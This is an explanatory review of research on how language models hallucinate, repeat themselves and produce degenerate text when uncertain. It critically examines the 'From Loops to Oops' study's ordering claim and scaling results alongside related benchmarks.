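# Hallucination and repetition: how language models fail when they are uncertain

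## What can a language model do when it does not know how to continue?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of writing and can reproduce many of the facts in them. When a text calls for a fact that the model never learned, the model may make up an answer, repeat itself, or decline to answer.

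In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) used a prompt about manga, or Japanese comics. It reads "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", followed by the number 1 to start the list. Haru Tanemura does not exist, so a model has no real titles to list. It might invent 25 plausible titles, such as *The Glass Orchard* and *Summer of the Paper Crane* (both made up here for illustration). It might repeat *The Glass Orchard* on every line. Or it might write that it knows of no artist by that name.

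### How the next word gets chosen

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The probabilities always add up to one, so there is always a token to pick. Stopping also requires picking a token, a special end marker that has a probability like any other. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and it appears only if those tokens are probable enough at that point.

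A *base model* has learned only to predict text, and it seldom ends an answer on its own. Ivgi and colleagues attribute this to training on sequences of a predetermined length, which gives the model little practice with end markers, so it keeps producing tokens until it reaches the output limit. It often finishes one list and starts another on a new subject, and the researcher has to work out where the answer ended. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, and it produces the end marker more readily. A *reasoning model* has also learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

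Suppose the text so far is "Haru Tanemura was born in", and only four tokens have a nonzero probability. The numbers below are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| Next token | Model's probabilities | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 50% | 100% | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| Osaka | 30% | 0% | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| Kyoto | 15% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
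| Nagoya | 5% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 0% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.65 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.89 | 1.43 |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so it writes "Tokyo" every time. The other methods draw a token at random. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The model gives each token a raw score u, and at temperature T the token's probability is exp(u/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities are squared, to 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.365, gives Tokyo a probability of 68%.

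*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced *top-p* or *nucleus sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, Tokyo and Osaka are not enough, since they add up to only 80%. Kyoto brings the total to 95%, so the method excludes Nagoya and divides the other three probabilities by 0.95.

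Every decoding method ends the sentence with the name of a city. Decoding can only choose among the model's candidate tokens, and in this example none of them begins a statement that the person does not exist.

### Missing knowledge and entropy

The bottom row of the table gives the *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. With four tokens, it is at most 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Entropy is often high even though the model knows the answer, or low even though it does not.

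*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, and more or better training could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from inherent randomness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of further data will let a model predict heads with more than 50% confidence. Text is full of this randomness because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Even on a plain factual question, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, a model that has learned the answer may still divide its probability among several correct phrasings. Entropy is then high even though no knowledge is missing. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) concludes that token entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty because it ignores what the tokens mean.

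A model can also be confident without knowing the answer, and this case matters more for this subject. A model with no information about Haru Tanemura could give "Tokyo" a 95% probability simply because a great many artists in its training text came from Tokyo. A model that doesn't know the answer does sometimes give varied ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. But when every sampled answer contains the same mistake, a method that looks for disagreement in meaning will rate the model as reliable. *Semantic Energy* (2025) tries to fix this weakness.

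In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge and certainty separately. They credit a model with knowing a fact if it answers a direct question correctly and consistently. They call a confident wrong answer an "uninformed guess" if the model lacks the fact, but a model can also know the right answer and still give a wrong one under a different prompt. To check that these two kinds of error differ, they altered the models' internal activity in a way that could help only where the knowledge was already present. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that a model could answer, compared with less than 8% on the others. The gap is modest, but it supports the distinction and means that some false answers have a cause other than missing knowledge.

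Repetition makes entropy even harder to interpret. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a small diagnostic test in which a model received a text that repeated one sentence about a cemetery. With each cycle, the model gave the next repeated token a higher probability, until the continuation was close to certain. Entropy would be low at that point, so the model would look confident regardless of what had started the repetition. Ivgi and colleagues also allow that once a model has begun to repeat or invent, its scores may no longer show the uncertainty that came before.

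For this reason, many experiments test models on things that do not exist, which they cannot know about, instead of trying to measure what they do not know. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) uses made-up names of animals, plants and medicines, and counts any information a model gives about them as hallucination. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 such terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens.

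The Tanemura prompt requires information that training cannot have supplied, but it also presupposes that the artist is real, so some of the invention that follows may come from accepting that premise. Six widely used models gave hallucinated answers to 16.2% of Jung and Gonen's questions about whether a thing existed, but to 33.4% of the questions about what it meant, which also take its existence for granted.

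### Telling the failures apart

*Repetition* is output that restates an item or sequence the model has already given. A *loop* is repetition that sustains itself, often until the model reaches its output limit. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked E2B, the smallest of the four Gemma 4 models they tested in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, to list the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

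The line between repetition and a loop is a convention. For lists, Lazaridis and colleagues counted a loop only when at least four consecutive lines had the same content, so three lines of "Volans" followed by a new constellation would be repetition but not a loop. When people checked 81 outputs by hand, they found that about 12% of those the detector had flagged were not loops, and that it had missed about 18% of the real ones.

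The Volans list is also a borderline case between repetition and *hallucination*, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported (*fabrication* means the same here). Volans is a real constellation, but it cannot be both the sixtieth and the sixty-first in the list. Ivgi and colleagues settle such cases by judging an item true or false at its first appearance and counting every later appearance as repetition, so one false title on 25 lines counts as one hallucination and 24 repetitions. The rule is sensible, but in a list of fixed length, each repeated line leaves one fewer line for a hallucination.

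*Degenerate text* follows a repetitive pattern or rephrases earlier content without copying it word for word. Ivgi and colleagues give the example of a list of web addresses that differ only in their last letter. Each address is new, so the list is not strict repetition, and some of the addresses may not exist, so it is close to hallucination. Ivgi and colleagues class it as degenerate because the text continues by following a pattern.

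Degenerate text is just as hard to separate from loops. When given a larger output limit, the two biggest Gemma 4 models sometimes spent thousands of tokens on a fact they could not determine, such as the title of one television episode. They repeatedly announced a fresh start and expressed the same doubt in slightly different words. Lazaridis and colleagues call this "doom looping". Under this report's definitions, it is degenerate text while the wording keeps changing and becomes a loop if the model starts repeating a fixed phrase, as happened in some runs. A detector that looks for exact copies will miss it until the wording stops changing.

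Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, and mention a common alternative, output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, use the second definition and exclude reasoning errors, such as writing 1+1=3. If a model with no information about an obscure but real artist guesses "Tokyo" and happens to be right, the answer is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is true but unsupported. Experiments that check answers against a key will count it as correct.

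*Abstention* means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or ending the answer early. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) covers three reasons for it. The question may be ambiguous, as when someone asks for the release date of *Casino Royale*, a title shared by more than one film. The model may lack the knowledge, as when someone asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. Or the request may be harmful, in which case a refusal is not evidence of what the model knows. This section is only about missing knowledge, but the three reasons are not wholly separate inside a model. In the small model Qwen3-4B, changing the internal activity tied to one reason also changed how often the model abstained for the others.

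An abstention can contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had passed as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them, usually about a related concept. For example, a model might say it knows nothing about Tanemura and then suggest a real artist with a false list of works. A model may also keep generating text after it has found a reason to stop. In a case from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 received a garbled string of characters, wrote that it should ask for clarification, and then produced another 19,498 tokens of analysis until it reached the limit. Asking for clarification would have been the right response, but the model never did so, and its output therefore doesn't count as an abstention.

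Language models differ widely in how often they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall and computed a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered wrongly about half the time and declined about one question in eight. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, and it declined about three questions in five. Later models know a good deal more, but the most accurate model still does not have the lowest hallucination rate. *All evaluations*, the testing company Artificial Analysis' page of current results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate on the same test, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate.

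### A common cause?

Researchers long studied loops and hallucinations separately. Holtzman and colleagues treated loops as a decoding problem, while work on hallucination dealt with facts and how to check them. Ivgi and colleagues proposed grouping repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as *fallback behaviours*, which a model produces when it cannot continue correctly. They attribute all three to epistemic uncertainty and argue that the model's strength determines which one appears. In their account, weaker models repeat themselves, while models with more parameters, longer training or instruction tuning hallucinate. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, similarly describe repetition as the simpler strategy, which smaller models use more.

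This hypothesis makes two claims, either of which could be wrong. The first is that both failures come mainly from missing knowledge, so supplying that knowledge should largely remove them. Loops over facts that the model demonstrably has would count against this claim. The second is that models repeat less and invent more as they grow, so strong models that went back to looping would count against it. The second claim might well be true even if the two failures had quite different causes.

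## In what order do the failures appear within one answer?

Ivgi and colleagues found that both failures often occur in the same answer, and in a fixed order. A model first lists the correct items it can recall, then hallucinates some, and then repeats items it has already given. Because a single model produces the whole answer, differences in size or training cannot explain the change. The order supports the idea that missing knowledge causes both failures, if the change happens because the model runs out of facts and then out of plausible inventions.

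Some of this order would appear whatever the cause. A model cannot repeat an item before giving it once, and it cannot correctly name a ninth planet of the solar system. The value of the finding depends on how much of the order these constraints do not explain.

### The questions and the labels

The study has four sets of prompts, and most of its experiments use unfinished lists like the Tanemura prompt. One example is "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so if a model fills all 25 lines, at least 20 will be wrong or repeated.

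| Dataset | Contents | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 hand-picked list questions | Colours in the Olympic rings | Complete list |
| Qampari | 100 list questions from an existing dataset | Manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami | Incomplete list |
| FakeQampari | Qampari questions with made-up names | Manga drawn by Haru Tanemura | None |
| BioGeneration | Biographies, 25 at each of five levels of popularity | Harrison Ford | The person's Wikipedia page |

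The argument relies mostly on TriviaFacts. Ivgi and colleagues started from nearly 300 candidate questions, which they wrote themselves or developed with ChatGPT. They kept those with a complete answer list, one usual name for each answer, and at least some answers that any graduate student could give. The main text of their paper allows up to 15 true answers per question, while the appendix allows only 10. A full list of 25 answers therefore contains at least 10 failures under the first limit and at least 15 under the second, so the argument holds under both.

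Qampari's labels are less reliable. Its answers for Ikegami leave out *Spider-Man: The Manga*, which he drew, so a model that named it would be marked as hallucinating.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each with 154 versions saved during training. The study also covers OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, their instruction-tuned versions, and Dolly, an instruction-tuned Pythia. Ivgi and colleagues left out the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload. They used greedy decoding except when studying decoding itself.

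Each item in a list is labelled correct, hallucinated or repeated under the first-appearance rule described earlier. The labelling stops where the model changes the subject, and a separate record shows whether the answer ended with an end marker, a new subject or text that ran on to the output limit. For biographies, a program called FActScore uses a version of ChatGPT to split the text into short statements and check each one against the person's Wikipedia page.

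### Twenty-five planets

One of the study's examples is a list of planets. The last column gives the value that each label receives in the scoring.

| Lines | Items | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Mars, Uranus, Venus, Saturn, Jupiter, Mercury, Neptune, Earth | Correct | 3 |
| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | Hallucination | 2 |
| 14–25 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Pallas, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas | Repetition | 1 |

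Lines 9 to 13 name real bodies that astronomers once counted as planets: Pluto until 2006, and the other four for decades after their discovery in the early 1800s. The label covers any wrong item, and here the wrong items are similar to the right ones. When the model began to repeat itself, it cycled through the four smaller bodies and never returned to Pluto or a true planet.

Ivgi and colleagues charted the largest Pythia model's answers to all 95 TriviaFacts questions. They report that within each answer, correct items came first, hallucinations next and repetitions last "almost without exception". They found the same order in other models and datasets, and when they sampled tokens instead of using greedy decoding.

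### Measuring the order

To put a number on this, Ivgi and colleagues define a *ShiftScore*. For a list of n items whose labels have the values f₁ to fₙ, the formula in the paper is

ShiftScore = (number of steps where fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

A step is a move from one line to the next, so the planets list has 24. If the expected order holds, the values fall from 3 to 2 to 1, but the inequality is backwards and counts the steps where the value rises or stays the same. In the planets list, 22 steps stay the same and two fall, so the score is 22/24 as printed. Reversing the inequality gives 24/24, as it should for a list that follows the expected order throughout.

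The sign may be only a misprint, but the paper's description of the tests does not show which version produced the results. Ivgi and colleagues released the models' outputs and the code that labels them, so readers can recompute the scores with either sign.

They compared each real list with 1,000 random shuffles of itself. They averaged the scores and then ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks two groups of scores together and checks whether one group tends to be higher. They included only lists with at least five different answers. They ran the test for 14 models on Qampari, on TriviaFacts, and on TriviaFacts at a temperature of 0.5. The 42 p-values ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻²⁸ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁹, and the largest was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Qampari.

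The order is therefore not random. But a list can score better than a random ordering without following the proposed order, because the score also rewards any grouping of equal labels. The table below shows this for the planets list, a rearranged version with the five hallucinations at the top, and a list of halogens that the paper gives as another example of model output.

| List | As printed | Inequality reversed | Average after shuffling the labels |
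|---|---|---|---|
| Planets, real order | 22/24 (0.92) | 24/24 (1.00) | 0.67 |
| Planets, hallucinations moved to the top | 23/24 (0.96) | 23/24 (0.96) | 0.67 |
| Halogens, real order | 20/24 (0.83) | 21/24 (0.88) | 0.71 |

In the rearranged list, every hallucination comes before every correct answer, which contradicts the hypothesis. The list still scores 0.96, far above the shuffled average, and with the inequality as printed, it scores higher than the real list. The p-values could have been just as small if models had hallucinated first and recalled facts afterwards.

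Ivgi and colleagues add that the U statistic was positive in every test. As usually defined, U counts how often a score from one group is higher than a score from the other, so it cannot be negative, and a positive value does not show direction. The evidence for direction comes from the charts and printed examples. The table of tests also gives no average ShiftScores, so it does not show how closely a typical list follows the order.

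### How much of the order is built in

Another problem is that Ivgi and colleagues describe randomly permuting the answers but do not mention relabelling them afterwards. If the labels move with the items, 48% of the shuffled planets lists will begin with a repetition, which is impossible in a real answer. It would be fairer to shuffle the names and then apply the first-appearance rule again.

This makes little difference for the planets list. The shuffled average rises from 0.67 to 0.72 with the inequality reversed, and to 0.69 with the inequality as printed. The real list still scores far higher, so impossible orderings explain only a small part of the gap.

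The shortage of correct answers matters more. Once the model had named eight planets, every later line had to be a failure. But the task alone does not explain why the model gave new wrong names first and repeated them later. It could have repeated "Mars" on line 9 and made up a planet on line 14.

The task also did not require the correct names to come before the wrong ones. The list contains thirteen different names, and if their order were random, the chance that all eight planets would come before the other five names would be 1 in 1,287. The planets probably came first because greedy decoding follows the most probable continuation, and the eight planets appear together in ordinary text far more often than Ceres or Juno does. A model could produce this order without any internal sign that it had run out of correct names.

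The halogens list only partly follows this order. It opens with two wrong answers, cesium and neon. Three real halogens follow (fluorine, bromine and iodine), then sulfur and phosphorus, which are wrong, and then chlorine. Near the end, the model repeats germanium, adds silicon, a new error, and then alternates between gallium and germanium. The correct answers still fall in the first third of the list, but the model started making mistakes before it had produced all of them.

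Repetitions would become more common towards the end of a list even if the model were no more uncertain there. Suppose a program draws 25 times at random from the same 13 names and may draw any name again. The chance of a new name is 100% on the first line, 49% on the tenth and 15% on the last. But the program's first 13 draws would all be different only about once in 49,000 tries. The language model's first 13 names were all different, so it was avoiding repetition while it still had new names to offer. It could have learned this from ordinary lists, which rarely contain the same item twice.

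This fits fairly well with Ivgi and colleagues' suggestion that a model repeats earlier text when it has nothing plausible to add, because that text is already known to suit the context. On line 14, repeating Vesta and Ceres again may have been more probable than any name the model had not used.

A rival explanation for why repetition comes last is that each repetition makes the next one more probable, as the test with the cemetery sentence showed. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment by Xu and colleagues with the same result, in which the probability eventually levelled off at a high value. If repetition is this hard to escape, it will tend to be the last stage of a long answer whatever started it, whether an accident or a lack of knowledge.

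### Does uncertainty rise along the list?

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes the order of failures as changing as uncertainty increases. Ivgi and colleagues describe it the same way, but they created uncertainty through their choice of questions and treated later lines as more uncertain, without measuring uncertainty at each line. This is reasonable at the point in a TriviaFacts list where the true answers run out. It is harder to justify between lines 9 and 14 of the planets list, because the model had no correct planet to give at either point.

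FakeQampari separates the two better. Haru Tanemura has no real manga, so a model knows as little on line 1 as on line 25. If it invents titles for ten lines and then starts repeating them, its knowledge of the artist has not changed, and it has only used up some of the titles it could plausibly invent. Ivgi and colleagues could count this as uncertainty about what to write next, but that would be broader than the lack of factual knowledge they began with. They report that the order holds regardless of the dataset, although their table of statistical tests does not include FakeQampari.

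The request for exactly 25 items does not fully explain the failures. Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the TriviaFacts prompts so that a model could stop when it had no more answers, but the models kept hallucinating and repeating, and seldom stopped or changed the subject. Most of them were base models, which are poor at ending their answers, so the experiment cannot show how a model that stops easily would behave.

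A direct test would track the model's probabilities across the list. The code that Ivgi and colleagues released saves the five most probable tokens at every step, so it can provide the data for such a test. As noted earlier, though, these probabilities are a poor guide to uncertainty once a loop has begun.

### Biographies

Lists are easy to label, but people more often ask for prose, where the order is less clear. The study's main example is a biography of the Spanish actress Elsa Pataky written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ivgi and colleagues present it as a gradual shift from correct claims through hallucinations and degenerate text to repetition. In the statement-by-statement labels, however, eight correct statements are followed by three hallucinations, six more correct statements and three more hallucinations. The biography switches from hallucinated back to correct statements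 three times before the first repetition.

The subject matter may explain this. The biography moves from Pataky's films to her marriage and birth, and then to her parents. The model may know some facts about each topic and lack others, so it could run out of facts several times in one text, whereas in a list about a single category it can run out of answers only once.

The labels are also less dependable here. "The Orphanage is a film" is labeled correct the first time and a hallucination the second time, although the second should count as a repetition. The statement that *The OA* is a Netflix series is true but labeled a hallucination, presumably because Pataky's Wikipedia page does not support it. Such errors make the order of failures harder to see and may make it look less consistent than it is.

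The end of the biography is better evidence for a middle stage of degenerate text. Before it copies whole sentences, the model goes through Pataky's films and television shows again in slightly different words. FActScore counts many of these rewordings as new facts, so the three-label system misses them.

Ivgi and colleagues detect rewording without checking facts by using a *DiversityScore*, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. A text of 150 tokens with 75 different ones scores 0.5. Ordinary writing also reuses words such as "the", so they compared the models' biographies with Wikipedia text about the same people. The Wikipedia scores almost always stayed above 0.6 for up to 512 tokens, and were often between 0.7 and 0.8. The weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 at around 150 tokens. Llama 3 8B did slightly better, but its score also fell towards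 zero as the text grew longer.

The comparison with Wikipedia shows that this is more than the normal reuse of common words. It is less certain whether missing knowledge is the cause, partly because the paper contradicts itself about whose biographies these are. The main text says they are about very well-known people, chosen because the model should be least uncertain about them, but the chart's caption says they are about rare ones. If the main text is right, diversity collapsed even for the people the models had the most information about.

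Ivgi and colleagues conclude that the shift towards degenerate text is continuous. The score cannot establish this, because it would fall smoothly even after a sudden change. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, 80 of them distinct, and then starts copying itself word for word. Its score is 0.8 at that point, 0.4 after 200 tokens and 0.2 after 400. The Pataky biography, with its reworded film list, is better evidence of a gradual change, but it is one example.

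Later models also produce this kind of text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes outputs from Qwen3.5 and Mistral models in which a fixed frame repeats while the words inside it change, much like the web addresses that differ by one letter. Other models in the same study went on to repeat a single symbol until they reached the output limit. These are extreme cases, and the study gives no estimate of how common each type is.

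*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of all generations, with repeated phrases that averaged 186 characters. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. As the title indicates, the prompts did not set a topic, so the models could write about things they knew. Missing facts are therefore an unlikely explanation for the degenerate text.

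### Copying from training text

A model that lacks an answer could also reproduce its training data. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that some very unusual inputs make models output passages from their training text word for word. Ivgi and colleagues therefore looked for this as a fourth fallback behaviour, especially at the points where models switched from a list or biography to another subject.

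They read outputs from several models, produced with both greedy decoding and random sampling. They also used Infini-gram, a tool for searching very large text collections, to look for matches to every stretch of 8 or 16 tokens. They found no copied passage longer than a few tokens, and the short matches were stock phrases such as "public static void main", a standard line in Java programs.

When the subject changed, the new text almost always repeated the earlier content, followed a fixed template, or began another list or biography in the same format. A few lists turned into computer code. The halogens list, for example, continued with instructions for downloading a periodic-table program and a note about its software licence. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that word-for-word recall is caused by something other than uncertainty about facts, and is more likely when the input looks unlike anything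 in the training data.

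## Do larger and longer-trained models invent more and repeat less?

Larger and longer-trained models invented more and repeated less in experiments by Ivgi and colleagues. They also gave more correct answers, so the extra hallucinations do not mean they were less accurate overall. Other studies disagree about whether larger models hallucinate more, partly because they count different things.

### Size and training length

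EleutherAI trained all eight Pythia models on the same data in the same way, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of parameter count. With greedy decoding on TriviaFacts, the small models recalled few answers and mostly repeated them. The larger models gave more correct answers, kept to the list format more reliably, and hallucinated on many of the lines where the small ones had repeated themselves. Ivgi and colleagues found the same trend on Qampari, at a temperature of 0.5, and when they added a colon to the end of each prompt.

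OLMo and Llama 2 followed the same trend, but with only two sizes of each, the study cannot show whether the change is steady. The OLMo models have 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the Llama 2 models have 7 and 70 billion, excluding the suspect 13-billion version.

Longer training had a similar effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens, very early in its training. Later versions repeated less and gave both more correct answers and more hallucinations. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and both OLMo models changed in the same way. The number of parameters stays fixed during training, so this shift doesn't require a larger model.

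On FakeQampari, where no answer can be correct, models with fewer than a billion parameters hallucinated about 15% of their answers, and larger models hallucinated over 30%. In a full list of 25 answers, that is roughly four invented items for the smaller models and eight for the larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

The trend also held for TriviaFacts prompts without a request for 25 items. With these prompts, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as Pythia model size increased, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

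Ivgi and colleagues also showed the base models three short lists that ended after the last correct answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then changed the subject much more often, but hallucinations still made up a larger share of the bigger models' answers. The 410-million-parameter Pythia usually wrote about five items and then repeated the whole list, including the prompt, until it reached the length limit. The labelling treated each new copy as a change of subject, so it wrongly counted these loops as abstentions.

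In biographies of very obscure people, larger Pythia models made more factual claims, and more of those claims were hallucinations. Ivgi and colleagues call this "an increasing rate of hallucinations". The phrase could mean more false claims per biography or a larger share of claims that were false, and one can rise without the other.

### Three measures of hallucination

The results without a requested length show why the measure matters.

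| Average per list | Smaller Pythia | Larger Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Repetitions | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| Hallucinations as a share of failures | 15% | 39% |

Hallucinations more than doubled even though total failures fell, and the share of failures that were hallucinations rose from 15% to 39%. This share is the most relevant figure for the claim that stronger models fail differently, because it doesn't depend on how often they fail.

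Someone reading the list would probably care more about a third measure, the share of distinct claims that are false. This share depends on the number of correct answers as well as the number of hallucinations. A new item from a larger model was more likely to be true if the number of correct answers grew by more than a factor of 2.1, and less likely if it grew by less.

The next table uses invented numbers for a list of 25 lines. Both large models give more correct answers than the small one and also hallucinate twice as often.

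| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Hallucinated | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Repeated | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| Hallucinations as a share of failures | 14% | 30% | 35% |
| Hallucinations as a share of distinct claims | 50% | 55% | 43% |

A larger model can be more accurate and still invent more, because repeating less leaves more lines for both correct and false items. In the Pythia results, the larger models repeated 6.7 fewer items per list. Hallucinations filled 3.3 of those lines, and the other 3.4 went to correct answers or were missing because the list ended or broke off earlier.

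Every distinct claim on FakeQampari is false by design. A small model that invents four manga titles and repeats them makes fewer false claims than a large model that invents eight, but it is no more truthful.

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. It is similar to the share of failures, but it counts abstentions and partly correct answers instead of repetitions. The rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 20% of questions right and 60% wrong and declines 20%, while its successor gets 60% right and 36% wrong and declines 4%. The hallucination rate rises from 75% to 90%, although the number of wrong answers falls by 40%. Models with equal knowledge can also have different rates. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and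 GPT-5's was 81%.

### Accuracy on real facts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of a biography's factual statements that Wikipedia supports, leaving out biographies that a model declined to write. According to Ivgi and colleagues, it found that larger models within a family are generally more precise. This can be consistent with the Pythia biographies, because a model that writes more can make more false statements even if they are a smaller share of the total.

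Min and colleagues hand-checked biographies written by two OpenAI models. InstructGPT made 26.3 factual statements per biography, of which 42.5% had support, and ChatGPT made 34.7, of which 58.3% had support. Although ChatGPT's precision was 16 points higher, both models averaged about 11 unsupported statements per biography, excluding irrelevant statements. This was not a test of size, since the models also differed in training and ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests.

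Precision also fell towards the end of a biography and for rarer people. ChatGPT's precision dropped from 80% to 16% as the subjects became less common. A model that writes longer biographies may therefore lose precision partly because the later facts are harder to get right.

Neither group of researchers could know exactly which facts were in the models' training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training their own models, with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on a database of facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject could be an album, the relation "track" and the object the name of a song. In the test, the model received the subject and the relation and had to supply the object.

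Hron and colleagues found that larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less when the set of facts stayed the same. With ten times as many facts, models of a given size hallucinated more because they had more to memorise. More training can therefore raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether the model sees the same facts again or has to learn new ones. Even the largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, got about 5% of the facts it had seen wrong. Every model got at least half of the facts it had not seen wrong, and very long training made these errors more common.

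This is strong evidence that larger models are more accurate on facts they were trained on. It does not rule out the pattern Ivgi and colleagues found. Each prompt called for a single object, so a model could not fill a list with false items or fall back on repeating itself. Hron and colleagues also warn that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

Increasing model size may reduce some kinds of factual error more than others. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. Failures to identify the subject of a question fell from about 55% to 12%, while errors in specific details fell much less. About 40% of the stronger models' responses contained exactly one false fact. These results show that a model can describe the right person and still invent a date, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the commercial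 models differ in other ways too.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Ivgi and colleagues cite this as agreeing with their own results, but it is weak support for a theory about missing knowledge. The 817 questions target popular misconceptions, so a false answer is often something the model learned from its training text. Larger models did better on questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions.

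The scoring also favours models whose answers don't address the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The smaller model's answer counts as truthful, as "No comment" would. Lin and colleagues also removed some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

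These choices do not explain the whole result. GPT-Neo/J was not used to select the questions, and its 6-billion-parameter version was still 12% less truthful than its 125-million-parameter version in a multiple-choice version of the test that required an answer.

### Do larger models get worse faster?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models start their answers more accurately but then deteriorate faster. The main comparison uses six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, along with some OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models. A Claude model with web search labelled most of the claims as supported or unsupported.

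The table shows a straight-line fit to the error rate over the course of a biography. The last two columns are calculated from Chakrabarti's figures, and the final one is a rough estimate from averages.

| Qwen3 parameters | Error at start | Rise by end, in points | Rise relative to start | Error at end | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.4% | 2.7 | 3% | 93% | 4.1 |
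| 1.7 billion | 82.5% | 7.1 | 9% | 90% | 5.5 |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 24.3 | 43% | 81% | 5.2 |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 17.7 | 44% | 58% | 3.7 |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 15.2 | 70% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 32 billion | 20.3% | 22.3 | 110% | 43% | 2.8 |

The relative rise increases with each step up in model size, but it is calculated by dividing by the starting error, which falls as models grow. Over a biography, the error rate rose by 24.3 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 15.2 points for the one with 14 billion. The relative rise still went from 43% to 70%, because the larger model's starting error was less than half as high. The smallest model started with an error rate of 90.4%, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11%, while the largest model's could have reached 393%.

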